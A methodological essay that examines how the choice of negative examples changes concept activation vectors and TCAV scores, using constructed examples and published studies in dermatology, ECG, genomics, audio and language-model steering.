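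These rates come from an extreme case, which Nicolson and colleagues avoid by leaving out layers where the gradient is the same for every image. In other layers the gradients differ between images, which should pull the averages towards 0.5. But many runs make the test very sensitive. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average just above 0.51 is significant with 500 runs.

The problem arises because the concept images stay the same in all 30 runs, whereas both image sets in the random pairs change. For a fairer baseline, the analyst would also keep one random set fixed in place of the concept images and train 30 vectors, each time with a different negative set. The analyst would repeat this for many random sets and compare the concept's average score with theirs.

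### An offset that every retrained vector shares

When the concept images come from a different source than the negatives, every retrained vector also shares the difference between the sources. Let μ_S be the mean activation of the source, such as a collection of texture pictures. The concept vector is then

(*x̄* − μ_S) + (μ_S − μ) − (*r̄ⱼ* − μ).

The first bracket is the difference between the concept images and other images in their source, and the second is the offset between the source and the pool. Adding more concept images reduces the chance error in a fixed set but leaves the offset unchanged. Random pairs contain no such offset because both sets come from the pool. The test therefore compares vectors that contain the offset with vectors that don't.

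This is the usual situation in tests of textures on ImageNet networks, including those by Nicolson and colleagues. Martin plotted the activations of 50 striped pictures from a texture database and 50 random ImageNet photographs in a late layer of Inception V3, and the two groups were clearly distinct. Some of the gap probably comes from the stripes, because the striped pictures that looked less like zebra stripes were closer to the photographs, but the plot can't show how much. When Martin plotted several concepts together, those in the same category tended to overlap, which would also happen if a whole category shared an offset.

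A meaningless set could pass the test, as the constructed layer from earlier shows. Its activations are for stripes, dots and "one pattern fills the frame". Striped close-ups have mean (1, 0, 2) and photographs have mean (0, 0, 0). An additional set of assorted close-ups of marble, gravel and cloth, with no stripes or dots, has mean (0, 0, 2). Each activation varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and every set has 50 images. The table gives the expected sensitivity for two classes, before the vectors are scaled to length one, with the average TCAV score in brackets. All rows use photographs as the negatives.

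| Images in the place of the concept | Class that ignores stripes, gradient (0, 0, 1) | Class that responds to stripes, gradient (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Striped close-ups | +2 (1) | +3 (1) |
| Random photographs, redrawn each time | 0 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) |
| Assorted close-ups | +2 (1) | +2 (1) |

Redrawing the negatives changes the sensitivities in the left column by only about 0.14, so the striped close-ups score 1 in nearly every run. They easily pass the significance test against random photographs, even though this class does not depend on stripes. The assorted close-ups pass just as easily, and an analyst could have given them any name.

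A significant result therefore means that the concept set differs consistently from the pool in some way that affects the class score, but that difference may not be the named concept. Drawing more random sets won't show whether it is, because it only makes the test better at detecting that a difference exists.

### Shuffling the concept labels

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau and colleagues draw their null vectors from the concept images themselves. Instead of using the gradient, their method, RCAV, moves each image's activations a fixed distance along the vector and counts the images whose class probability does not fall. Each concept's negatives are the other concepts in its group, so the negatives for stripes are dots and zigzags.

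To make a null vector, the researchers shuffle the labels across all the striped, dotted and zigzagged images and train as before, so the "striped" set and the negative set are both random mixtures of the three patterns. They repeat this 500 times. The *p*-value is the share of null vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the concept's score. Because this test compares one concept vector with individual null vectors, extra shuffles make the *p*-value more precise without making tiny differences significant.

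In the ImageNet experiments, the concept images and the negatives are all textures from Broden, so neither the real vectors nor the null vectors contain a shift from photographs to textures. Shuffling alone would not remove this shift if striped textures were compared with photographs. Each shuffled set would contain about half of each, so the shift would nearly cancel in the null vectors, but the real vector would keep all of it. With 50 textures and 50 photographs, a typical null vector would contain only about a tenth of the shift, in either direction.

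Pfau and colleagues tested their method on pairs that should be unrelated, such as textures and the great white shark class, in five layers of GoogLeNet. They counted every significant result as a false positive. These are the rates for textures and sharks, before any correction for multiple tests:

| Null | RCAV scores | TCAV scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random directions | 40% | 80% |
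| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Some of these may be true positives, because nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses texture to recognise sharks. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth and chose the pairs because a connection seemed unlikely. The differences between the rows are still informative because the network and class stay the same.

The t-test's rate of 100% comes from a variant of the original procedure. In the code published with *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, the t-test for TCAV resamples the same concept images and the same negatives, with replacement, instead of drawing new negatives. Any difference between the two collections, even one due to chance, is therefore present in every run. Pfau and colleagues attribute the high rate to a t-test that underestimates the variance of the null vectors' scores. A shared difference would cause this underestimate, because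 resampling the same images doesn't measure how much the result would change with other images.

The code also treats ties differently for the two methods. For RCAV, a null score exactly as far from 0.5 as the concept's score counts toward the *p*-value, but for TCAV it doesn't. A concept with a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1 therefore always gets a *p*-value of zero, since no null score can be farther from 0.5. If the published rates came from this version of the code, ties could explain part of the gap between 13% and 60%.

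The middle row uses untrained vectors with random entries. It has more significant results than the top row, so these vectors' scores must usually be closer to 0.5 than those of the shuffled vectors. This is probably because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A vector trained on real images tends to follow the directions with more variation, and photographs of the same class may respond to them in similar ways. This is a reason to make baselines from real images, with the same training procedure as the concept vector.

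### Drawing the baseline from the concept's own source

A better control for striped textures against photographs would use other textures as baseline concepts. The analyst would draw, say, 40 random sets from the same texture collection, each as large as the striped set. Each set would stay fixed while concept vectors are trained for it against the same batches of photographs used for the striped set. If stripes matter to the class beyond being textures, their average result should differ clearly from the 40 baseline averages. If it is higher than all of them, the one-sided *p*-value is 1/41, or about 0.024. This control accounts for both the source offset and chance error because each baseline set has the same offset and a chance error of its own.

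The comparison works better with sensitivities than with TCAV scores. In the constructed layer, the striped and assorted close-ups each score 1 for both classes, so comparing the scores would miss the effect of stripes in the right-hand column. The sensitivities are equal for the class that doesn't depend on stripes and differ by 1 for the class that does. The analyst has to keep the vectors at their original lengths, because scaling them to length one would change these differences.

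The same idea works for other kinds of concept. Baselines for concept images from a search engine could be the results of unrelated searches. For ACE, they could be random segments padded and enlarged in the same way as the discovered concepts. For Captum's text tutorial, a baseline concept could replace the praise with random words and keep the surrounding full stops. If "chair" then scored as high as "so good", the score would have little to do with praise.

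In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) examined a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of day-long heart recordings. Their three concepts were irregular timing between beats, abnormal beats and closeness to a change of rhythm. In each of 200 trials, they drew up to 300 windows that showed the concept and 300 comparison windows, and trained a vector on them. They also trained a null vector on two samples drawn at random, regardless of the concept. All the windows came from the same database, so a difference in source could not explain any gap between the concept's scores and the null scores.

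Eight of the nine combinations of concept and layer were still significant. The network may use the concepts, but windows with irregular timing also come from atrial fibrillation more often, so the timing vector could encode the diagnosis instead. To check this, Jennah and colleagues rebuilt all the vectors using only windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same. One lost significance, another gained it, and the result for irregular timing in the last layer they tested changed from significantly negative to significantly positive. The first test did not reveal that reversal because its null vectors showed only what happens when the concept label is random.

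The rebuilt vectors could still encode other differences, as Jennah and colleagues point out. The database has only 84 recordings, and a few patients may account for most of the abnormal beats. A random sample of windows would mix all the patients, so its null vectors would not reflect this imbalance. The analyst could instead draw the baseline windows from the same patients, in the same proportions as the concept windows.

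Texture collections raise a similar problem. A random mixture of textures always has an average close to that of the whole collection, whereas a single kind of texture, such as stripes, has its own average. Suppose the sensitivities for different kinds of texture have a standard deviation of 1, those for mixtures of 50 pictures have a standard deviation of 0.2, and both are centred on the same value. If the sensitivity for stripes is 0.6 above that value, it will probably be higher than those for all 40 mixtures. But if the sensitivities for kinds of texture follow a normal distribution, about 11 out of 40 kinds would have a higher sensitivity than stripes. An analyst who wants to claim that the zebra class depends on stripes in particular should therefore use whole kinds of texture, such as 50 pictures of marble or 50 of woven cloth, as the baseline concepts.

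## What happened when the negatives were changed and the concept images were not

The constructed examples prove that changing the negatives can reverse a TCAV score, but few experiments on real networks have changed only the negatives. The clearest is by Nicolson and colleagues, who trained vectors for the same skin-lesion concepts against two kinds of negatives.

### Random lesions and lesions without the feature

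Nicolson and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it further to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in the ISIC 2019 collection of lesion images. The network ranked a melanoma above a non-melanoma lesion about 91% of the time. The concept images came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts have labelled clinical features such as streaks and visible blood vessels. Each feature is labelled typical (or regular), atypical (or irregular), or "absent". The researchers trained 30 vectors for each of 12 clinical concepts, with 70 images per concept.

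When the negatives were random images, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were 50–65% accurate; guessing would achieve 50%. The researchers therefore replaced the random images with images in which experts had marked the feature as absent, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. Classifiers for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which the researchers labelled by hand because the network might wrongly rely on them, reached 80–90%.

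The random images were almost certainly other skin lesions, since any classifier could tell a lesion from an unrelated photograph. If so, some of them would have shown the concept. If a share *p* of the negatives are indistinguishable from the concept images, and the two sets are equally large, even a perfect detector has an accuracy of 1 − *p*/2, which is 90% when *p* is 20%. So unless the features were very common, concept examples among the negatives explain only a small part of the poor accuracy. The network may hardly represent these features, or 70 images may be too few to find them.

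Nicolson and colleagues modelled the experiment on an earlier paper by Yan and colleagues on skin-cancer diagnosis, but could not tell from it which negatives Yan's team had used.

### Why opposite concepts became similar

With the "absent" negatives, vectors for opposed concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels), were often the most similar pairs, although Nicolson and colleagues expected them to point away from each other. The vector for regular vessels had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

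A cosine of 0.11 is an angle of about 84 degrees, so the two vectors were similar only compared with the rest. The researchers still concluded that the vectors did not represent the concepts they were named after. Their explanation is that regular and irregular vessels shared a negative set, but they did not test this separately.

A constructed layer shows how this could work. It has one activation for regular vessels, one for irregular vessels and one for vessel-free skin. Lesions with regular vessels sit at (1, 0, 0), those with irregular vessels at (0, 1, 0) and those without vessels at (0, 0, 1). The means for the two concepts are at right angles. Subtracting the vessel-free mean from each gives

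(1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1).

The two vectors have a dot product of 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2. All of that similarity comes from the −1 component that both vectors get from the negatives.

Vectors trained against random lesions also share a pool, but there every concept shares it, so no pair stands out for that reason. The random pool also contains lesions with vessels. If 20% have regular vessels, 20% irregular vessels and 60% none, its mean is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the vectors become

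(0.8, −0.2, −0.6) and (−0.2, 0.8, −0.6).

The cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.04. Each vector now has a small component pointing away from the other kind, which almost exactly offsets their shared component pointing away from vessel-free examples.

Sampling noise could have the same effect even in a layer that doesn't represent vessels at all. In such a layer, regular, irregular and vessel-free lesions all have the same distribution of activations. If both vectors use the same negative images and all the sets are the same size, each difference of means is the chance error in the mean of its own concept images minus the chance error in the mean of the shared negatives. When the layer has very many activations that vary independently, the cosine between the two differences is again close to 1/2. These classifiers were so inaccurate that noise probably made up a large part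 of each vector. Giving each concept its own half of the "absent" images would remove the shared noise, but not the shared mean.

The two vectors may also be similar because both encode the presence of vessels. Regular and irregular vessels are opposites only among lesions that have vessels. When the negatives are lesions without vessels, both vectors should encode that difference, so a similarity between them would be correct. The label "regular" would be misleading, however, because much of that vector would represent "has vessels". The reported cosines can't distinguish this explanation from shared noise.

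### Scores that stayed about the same

Changing the negatives affected the accuracies and the pattern of similarities, but Nicolson and colleagues describe the TCAV scores as not qualitatively different. With either set of negatives, many clinical concepts had consistent scores across layers. Atypical and irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect.

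The researchers nevertheless concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores for the clinical concepts. The classifiers trained on random negatives were too inaccurate, and the vectors trained on "absent" negatives had the wrong similarities. Their conclusion is sensible, because a plausible score is weak evidence that a vector is right when a doubtful vector gives the same score.

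One reason the scores might agree when the directions differ is that the TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. In the constructed layer, suppose the malignancy score has gradient (1, 5, 0) for every image, so that regular vessels raise it a little and irregular vessels raise it a lot. The table gives the sensitivities, with the TCAV scores in brackets.

| Concept | Against lesions without vessels | Against random lesions |
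|---|---|---|
| Regular vessels | +1 (1) | −0.2 (0) |
| Irregular vessels | +5 (1) | +3.8 (1) |

Both vectors turn by about 14 degrees when the negatives change. The score for irregular vessels stays at 1 because their effect is far larger than that of either negative set. The score for regular vessels drops from 1 to 0 because they are more suspicious than no vessels but less suspicious than the average lesion. An analyst who tested only strongly suspicious features would conclude that the choice of negatives hardly matters.

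The concept images could also have kept the scores stable, since they were the same 70 in both conditions. Irregular features are warning signs for melanoma, so the images that show them probably include more melanomas than either negative set. Both versions of the vector would then point partly from harmless lesions towards malignant ones, and the malignancy score would rise along both, even if neither had captured vessels or streaks. Jennah and colleagues found a similar overlap between concept and diagnosis in their heart recordings.

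The conclusion that the TCAV scores were "not qualitatively different" is a judgement about plots with wide error bars, and a concept's score close to the null could cross it without changing the overall pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that different negatives can change which concepts look related, but much weaker evidence that TCAV scores are robust to the choice of negatives.

The results for the hand-labelled concepts suggest that more accurate classifiers would not have resolved the problem. The researchers randomly flipped the images to remove a bias in where the concepts appeared. The "ruler" score was then above the null in one layer and below it in a later one, although the classifiers for the two layers differed by less than 1% in accuracy.

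### An attack on the vector itself

Schnoor and colleagues warn about arbitrary non-concept data and illustrate the worst case with an adversarial attack, a deliberate manipulation meant to produce a false explanation.

The attacker chooses a sign for each class and searches for a vector *w* that pushes the class's values away from that sign, which drives its TCAV score towards 0 or 1. A count of signs changes in jumps, so Schnoor and colleagues replace it with a smooth function that an optimiser can follow. They ran the attack on a middle layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes. For three of the classes, two choices of signs produced visibly different distributions of conceptual sensitivity.

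The search adjusts *w* directly, and its objective contains no concept images or negative images, so the resulting vector need not separate stripes from anything. The attack proves that a layer contains directions with misleading scores, but not that an analyst could arrive at one by choosing different negatives. Algebra almost guarantees that such directions exist. If 100 zebra photographs have linearly independent gradients, then for any pattern of 100 plus and minus signs, some vector gives exactly those signs.

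An attacker who wanted to get *w* from a difference of means while keeping the concept images fixed would need negatives whose average activations equal *x̄* − *cw* for some positive number *c*. A small *c* would put the negatives very close to the concept images, so slightly altered copies of the striped pictures might work.

An attacker could also distort TCAV scores badly with unaltered photographs. Suppose all the zebra photographs have the same gradient. The attacker takes 1,000 ordinary photographs, calculates the dot product of each one's activations with that gradient, and uses the 50 with the highest values as "random" negatives. If the values follow a normal distribution, these 50 average about two standard deviations above the mean of the pool. Any concept whose images average less than that will have a negative sensitivity and a TCAV score of 0. The attack would be weaker when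 gradients vary between zebras, but it changes only the negatives, which is the kind of change the warning describes.

The usual checks for sampling noise might not reveal the effect of choosing one pool of negatives over another. In their later work on graded scores, Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity by its standard deviation across redrawn CAVs and convert the result into a probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For stripes and outdoor scenes in the earlier layer, the sensitivity was 5 standard deviations below zero with 1,000 negatives from one pool and 25 above zero with 1,000 from the other. The calculated probabilities would therefore be almost exactly 0 and 1, and each would be correct for its own pool.

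### Changing the whole dataset

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* reports a much larger change in direction. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on labelled images from ADE20k and the other on images from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden.

The cosine between the two vectors for the same concept averaged about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock". Yet the vectors detected their concepts well. On average, they ranked an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

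Nicolson and colleagues cite this result in support of their explanation for the skin lesions, while noting that Ramaswamy and colleagues did not discuss changing only the negatives. The result can't isolate them because the concept images changed too. With a difference of means, and with *x̄* for the concept images and *z̄* for the negatives, the two vectors differ by

(*x̄*_ADE − *x̄*_Pascal) − (*z̄*_ADE − *z̄*_Pascal).

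The rocks may look different in the two datasets, and so may the pictures without rocks. The experiment measures only the combined effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this effect comes from differences between the datasets, including how common each concept is. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

Some of the difference may also come from ordinary instability. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' test of support vector machines, redrawing only the random photographs lowered the average cosine to 0.40. A cosine of 0.08 is lower, but it should be compared with the cosine between two vectors trained on separate samples from the same dataset, which would also be below 1.

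Pairing rock images from ADE20k with negatives from Pascal would keep the concept images fixed, but the vector would then also encode differences in style between the two datasets. A better-controlled experiment would use one dataset and compare the same rock images first with rock-free landscapes and then with rock-free rooms.

### The search for a reversed score

No clear published case has come to light in which changing only the negatives reversed a TCAV score, whether in pathology, EEG, audio, text or ordinary photographs. One may exist but be hard to find, because papers seldom mention their negatives in the title or abstract. Such a reversal is easy to demonstrate by calculation, but most studies seem to use one kind of negative throughout.

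Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that processes electrical recordings of the brain in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023). Their random examples came mostly from hospital recordings of people at rest, but the recordings of people moving a fist, or imagining moving one, came from a different dataset. Every fist vector could therefore contain the difference between the two datasets. In one of their checks, the concept "left fist" scored significantly high for the class "left fist", and "right fist" scored significantly low. A difference between datasets would have pushed both scores in the same direction, so the contrast between left and right must have outweighed it. This check does not show the same for their other concepts, and Madsen and colleagues did not try other negatives.

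*Beyond Genre* (Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur, 2025) tested whether audio models associate genres with the singer's gender or language. For "female vocals", it used equal numbers of tracks with and without a female singer from each genre. Without this balance, the negatives would contain more metal and hip-hop, and the vector would partly encode "not metal". Unusually, the score does not use a gradient. It counts the tracks of a genre that fall on the concept's side of the boundary, so the negatives affect it through the intercept as well as the direction. One model, MERT, placed classical music far on the non-female side, while the other three placed it on the female side. All four vectors came from the same balanced tracks, so this disagreement comes from the models and not from the negatives.

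*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) uses no negatives and forms each vector by averaging the network's representations of the concept examples. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, describes this kind of averaging as a way to reduce the influence of randomly chosen negatives. But averaging still implies a choice of negatives, because a plain average equals a difference of means in which the negatives average zero, and real text may not average anywhere near zero. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), also on abusive language, separates concept examples from random ones. If the vectors are differences of means, adding random negatives would shift the unscaled sensitivities to all concepts together, like any other change of negatives. Running both designs on one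 classifier with the same examples would test whether any signs change.

*E-TCAV* (2026) compares photographs of celebrities wearing a necktie to photographs of celebrities without one, instead of to random pictures, and obtains scores near 1 for the class "not blonde". The paper infers that removing the tie would lower the "not blonde" score. However, the pictures without ties presumably include nearly all the women, who may be blonde more often than the men, so the vector could encode the person's sex. Using pictures of men without ties as negatives would help test this.

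The nearest published reversal comes from genomics, and it has a different cause. Yang and Mahony (2026), in *TPCAV*, trained networks to predict where particular proteins bind to DNA. Many of these proteins recognise a short sequence pattern called a motif, so we know in advance that a protein's motif should raise the predicted binding. To define the concept, they inserted copies of the motif into random stretches of the human genome. Standard TCAV gave the expected positive result for most proteins, but for two of them, CTCF in a liver cell line and NANOG in a stem cell line, the motif appeared to lower the predicted binding.

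Yang and Mahony attribute this to redundant activations. Some activations in the CTCF network rise when the motif is present and others fall, and all of them are correlated. The linear classifier can therefore separate the two sets using activations that lower the prediction, even though the motif raises it overall. When they decorrelated the activations with principal component analysis before training the vectors, every protein's motif had a positive influence.

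The negatives are unlikely to be the cause here, because random DNA with and without an inserted motif is a very fair contrast. The estimator is a more likely cause. Yang and Mahony used the layer just before the final dense layer. If that last layer is a single linear step, moving along the difference of means changes the raw score by exactly the average score difference between sequences with and without the motif. The result would then be positive whenever inserting the motif raises the score on average. A trained classifier doesn't guarantee a positive result even in that case, because it also uses the correlations among the activations.

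A test of negatives needs known answers like these, because a reversal alone doesn't show which score was right. Rahman and colleagues provide some for skin lesions. They trained 16 networks, each to detect one clinical feature, and checked whether TCAV would identify that feature as the most important. It did so for 11 networks and failed for the other five, including all four vision transformers. This result alone doesn't show how much the negatives contributed to the failures. One could measure that by keeping the concept images fixed and training the vectors once against random lesions and once against lesions without the feature.

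## Ways to choose negatives, and what each one measures

Random lesions and lesions without the feature are only two of the negative sets an analyst could choose. The choice determines which properties are held equal between the positives and the negatives. When the vector is a difference of means, any property that is equally strong on average in both sets cancels, and any property that differs on average stays in the vector.

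| Negatives | Question | What cancels | What can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | How do the concept images differ from the average image in the pool? | Properties equally common in both | Every other difference from the pool |
| Images labelled as lacking the concept | How do images with the concept differ from images without it? | Properties equally common in both | Anything that tends to accompany the concept, such as a diagnosis |
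| Images of the same class without it | How do they differ within one class? | The average difference between classes | Other differences within the class |
| Images matched on background or source | How do they differ when the background or source is alike? | The matched property | Every unmatched property |
| Edited copies of the same images | What does adding the concept change? | Everything the edit leaves alone | Traces of the editing |
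| Other concepts | What sets this concept apart from the others on the list? | What the concepts share | The absence of the other concepts |
| None | How do the concept images differ from an all-zero activation? | Nothing | Whatever all activations share |

### Images labelled as lacking the concept

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) builds a library of concepts for diagnosing classifier errors, and trains each vector against examples that lack the concept. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) also chooses negatives that lack the concept, but works with chest X-rays. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, it uses X-rays with that label as positives and X-rays without it as negatives.

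Compared with using random images, removing concept examples from the negatives often lengthens a difference of means without changing its direction, as with the red objects in Elements. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to tell smiling celebrities from unsmiling ones after adding a watermark to every photograph. The watermark was usually bolder on the smiling faces, and the network learned to rely on it as a shortcut.

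In a constructed example, half the photographs have a bold watermark and half have a faint one. Smiles appear in 90% of the bold-watermark photographs and 10% of the faint-watermark ones. A layer has one activation for a bold watermark and one for a smile, so its average activations are (1, 0.9) for bold-watermark photographs, (0, 0.1) for faint-watermark ones and (0.5, 0.5) for all photographs. Subtracting the negatives' average from the bold-watermark average gives a "bold watermark" vector of (1, 0.8) with faint-watermark negatives and (0.5, 0.4) with random ones. These vectors point in the same direction. If a network's smile score depended only on the smile, both would give a TCAV score of 1, even though the watermark had no effect on the smile score.

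Labels matter more for classifiers that give extra weight to negatives resembling the concept. They also matter when "absent" is narrower than "not this concept", as with the skin lesions that had no visible vessels at all. But labels don't remove the influence of attributes that correlate with the concept. Patients with enlarged hearts are probably older and sicker than other patients, so the cardiomegaly vector could also encode age and illness.

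### The same class without the concept

Delzer and Bender keep the smile out of the vector by taking both the positive and negative examples from one class. In the constructed layer, smiling photographs average (1, 1) with a bold watermark and (0, 1) with a faint one, so the vector is (1, 0). They consider this usually necessary, because otherwise the vector mixes the watermark with the features that should determine the class.

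The mixture matters because they use the vector to repair the network. One of the methods they test, P-ClArC, gives every image the same value along the vector, so later layers can't use differences in that direction. With (1, 0), this removes the watermark and leaves the smile unchanged. With (1, 0.8), it would leave 62% of the shift that a bold watermark causes and remove 22% of the shift that a smile causes.

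Delzer and Bender state that the design assumes both sets represent the class as a whole. This assumption is hard to satisfy when a shortcut is strong, because few smiling faces then have a faint watermark. If those few have slight smiles, with an average activation of 0.6, the vector becomes (1, 0.4) and again includes part of the smile.

Choosing the class by the network's predictions instead of the true labels would make this worse. A network that relies on the watermark will classify a face with a faint watermark as "smiling" only if the smile is obvious. The negatives would then smile more broadly than the positives, so the vector would partly represent "less smiling".

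Some estimators can still give misleading sensitivities when the negatives come from the same class as the positives. In a two-dimensional simulation by Pahde and colleagues, a model separated two classes and ignored a concept that was present in part of one class. They trained concept vectors on that class alone, using samples with the concept as positives and samples without it as negatives. The sensitivity was correctly zero for PatternCAV, but for the classifier-based vector it depended on the direction of unrelated noise.

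Two medical studies use the same design. In one version of their skin-cancer audit, Rahman and colleagues used only benign images for both the concept and random sets, so the vector can't encode the average difference between melanomas and benign lesions. Jennah and colleagues rebuilt their heart-rhythm vectors from windows without atrial fibrillation, which reversed one of their nine results in the same network. That reversal can't be attributed to the negatives alone, because the positive windows also changed.

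Restricting the windows may also have changed what the concept means. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm, so any irregular windows without it must have another cause, and premature beats are a common one. The vector for irregular timing could therefore partly encode abnormal beats, which Jennah and colleagues treat as a separate concept.

Jennah and colleagues then trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and repeated the analysis on each. In four of the nine combinations of concept and layer, the original network and at least one copy gave significant results in opposite directions. Irregular timing in the last layer, the result that had reversed, was significantly positive in three of the five networks and negative but not significant in the other two. They count three combinations as replicating, but one of these was not significant in the original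 network, so only two meet their definition. These differences don't undermine an audit of a single network, but a claim about how such networks detect atrial fibrillation requires testing more than one.

### Matched images and edited copies

An analyst with labels for background or source can match on those too, for instance by making grass equally common in both sets. Without labels, the analyst can match images by their activations, but whether this has any effect depends on how the matching is done.

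*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) pairs images that differ in one concept, such as a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, so that the total distance between paired activations is as small as possible. Each image belongs to exactly one pair. The matching helps an analyst who wants to examine individual pairs. But the average of the pair differences equals the difference between the two sets' average activations, so the matching would not change a difference-of-means CAV.

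*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead pairs each positive activation with the nearest negative, and several positives can share the same negative. (A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its output.) Suppose nine of ten bold-watermark photographs show a smile, but only one of ten faint-watermark photographs does. One-to-one pairing gives (1, 0.8) again. With sharing, all nine smiling positives pair with the one smiling negative, and the vector becomes (1, 0).

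However, a single photograph now makes up 90% of the negative average, so anything else unusual about that photograph affects the average too. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* limits this problem by searching for neighbours within small batches. Matching on activations can also remove part of the concept, since a negative may be the nearest match partly because its watermark is fairly bold.

Analysts can avoid searching for matched negatives by editing copies of the same images. Pahde and colleagues cut plasters out of some photographs of skin lesions and pasted them onto others, then subtracted the activations of each original from those of its edited version. This cancels the effects of the patient, the lesion and the camera, but not those of the pasted edges, so a careful analyst would paste patches of plain skin onto the negatives in the same way. Pahde and colleagues used these differences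 as a reference for judging corrected networks and didn't compare them with random negatives, so their results don't show how much editing improves on a random pool.

An analyst with edited copies can also run both versions through the network and compare the scores directly. For a small edit,

*h*(*f*(*x*₊)) − *h*(*f*(*x*₋)) ≈ ∇*h* · (*f*(*x*₊) − *f*(*x*₋)),

where *x*₊ is the image with the concept and *x*₋ the one without it. If the score rises when the plaster is present but the sensitivity to the plaster CAV is negative, either the CAV is a poor summary of the edit or the edit is too large for the approximation.

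Measured comparisons of matched and random negatives seem to be scarce. A fairly clean one comes from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, although it concerns the training of a network and not a CAV. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained a text encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers, on pairs of answers, and varied the negatives. The results are AUROC values, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

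| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.679 |
| No negatives | 0.650 |
| Answers to other questions, drawn at random | 0.705 |
| Different answers to the same question | 0.759 |

According to the paper, topic alone often separates answers to different questions, so the encoder can succeed without learning the distinction that matters. Striped textures and holiday photographs pose the same problem for a CAV, because features other than stripes can separate them. However, training changes the encoder, whereas a CAV describes a fixed network, so the size of the improvement may not carry over.

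*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) also matches examples by design, in this case for language models. It builds steering vectors from lists of clues. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it subtracts the activations for "money, finance, bonds, reserve" from those for "money, finance, teller, account". The shared clues hold the topic fixed. *AutoLexSteer* also discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens, since the vector could otherwise encode length.

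An AI judge scored this method's outputs from 0 to 2, alongside those of an older method that takes its contrast from multiple-choice answers. In the test of steering towards refusal, the clue lists scored 1.66 on harmful requests, against 1.36 for the older method. On harmless requests, which a model shouldn't refuse, they scored 0.28 against 0.58. The result is encouraging, but the methods differ in their positive prompts as well as their negative ones, and both use matched pairs, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether matched negatives work better than random ones.

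### A pool of other concepts

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses other concepts as negatives and collects them automatically. Its software proposes attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" or "blue eyes", and finds image regions that show them. The vector for an attribute is the average activation of its regions minus the average for an equal number of regions showing other attributes. All the regions are cut out in the same way, so most of the effect of cutting them out should cancel in the subtraction.

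As with any relative CAV, the result depends on what else is on the list. ConEx also uses the vectors to map where a concept appears in an image. It marks only the places where the activations have a positive dot product with the vector, so the choice of negatives affects the map.

In a constructed example, a layer has one activation for eyes and one for blue. Blue eyes are at (1, 1), brown eyes at (1, 0), blue sky at (0, 1), and ears and fur at (0, 0). With ears and fur as negatives, the "blue eyes" vector is (1, 1), which gives blue eyes a value of 2 and brown eyes and blue sky a value of 1 each. With brown eyes as negatives, the vector is (0, 1). Brown eyes then get a value of 0 on the map, but blue sky gets the same value as blue eyes.

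One of the quality measures that Elisha and colleagues propose can't help in choosing negatives. It is the average cosine between the vector and the activations of test regions that show the concept. The vector that maximizes it is the average of those activations, each scaled to length one, with no negatives subtracted. A high value could therefore reflect what all regions have in common, whether or not they show the concept.

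The work on word meanings gives some idea of how much the contrast matters. For each of "bank", "clinic" and "guilt", Wang and colleagues built five vectors towards the word, each from a different related word. The cosines between vectors for the same word were around 0.3 to 0.4, or angles of roughly 66 to 73 degrees. Some of that difference comes from the positive clues, which also varied. The "bank" vector trained against "treasury" reliably turned sentences that would have ended in "treasury" into ones about a bank, but it made sentences that would have ended in "lender" end in some other related word.

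Averaging the five vectors pools the five contrasts with equal weights. This raised the average score from 1.28 to 1.46 out of 2 on sentences that already suggested the target word. The pooled vector also worked on related words that Wang and colleagues had held out, scoring 0.59, compared with 0.23 on unrelated sentences. Pooling is a reasonable choice when the question is about "bank rather than any of its neighbours", which is different from asking about "bank rather than treasury".

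### Vectors made from positives alone

*Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* avoids the choice by using no negatives. It averages the activations of the concept examples instead of training a classifier, because the classifier's results varied so much with the choice of random texts that they were not reproducible.

Averaging removes this source of variation, but it also sets the negative mean to zero. Let *m* be the average activation over all texts and *d* the amount by which the concept examples differ from it. The vector is then *m* + *d*, and its sensitivity is

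∇*h* · *m* + ∇*h* · *d*.

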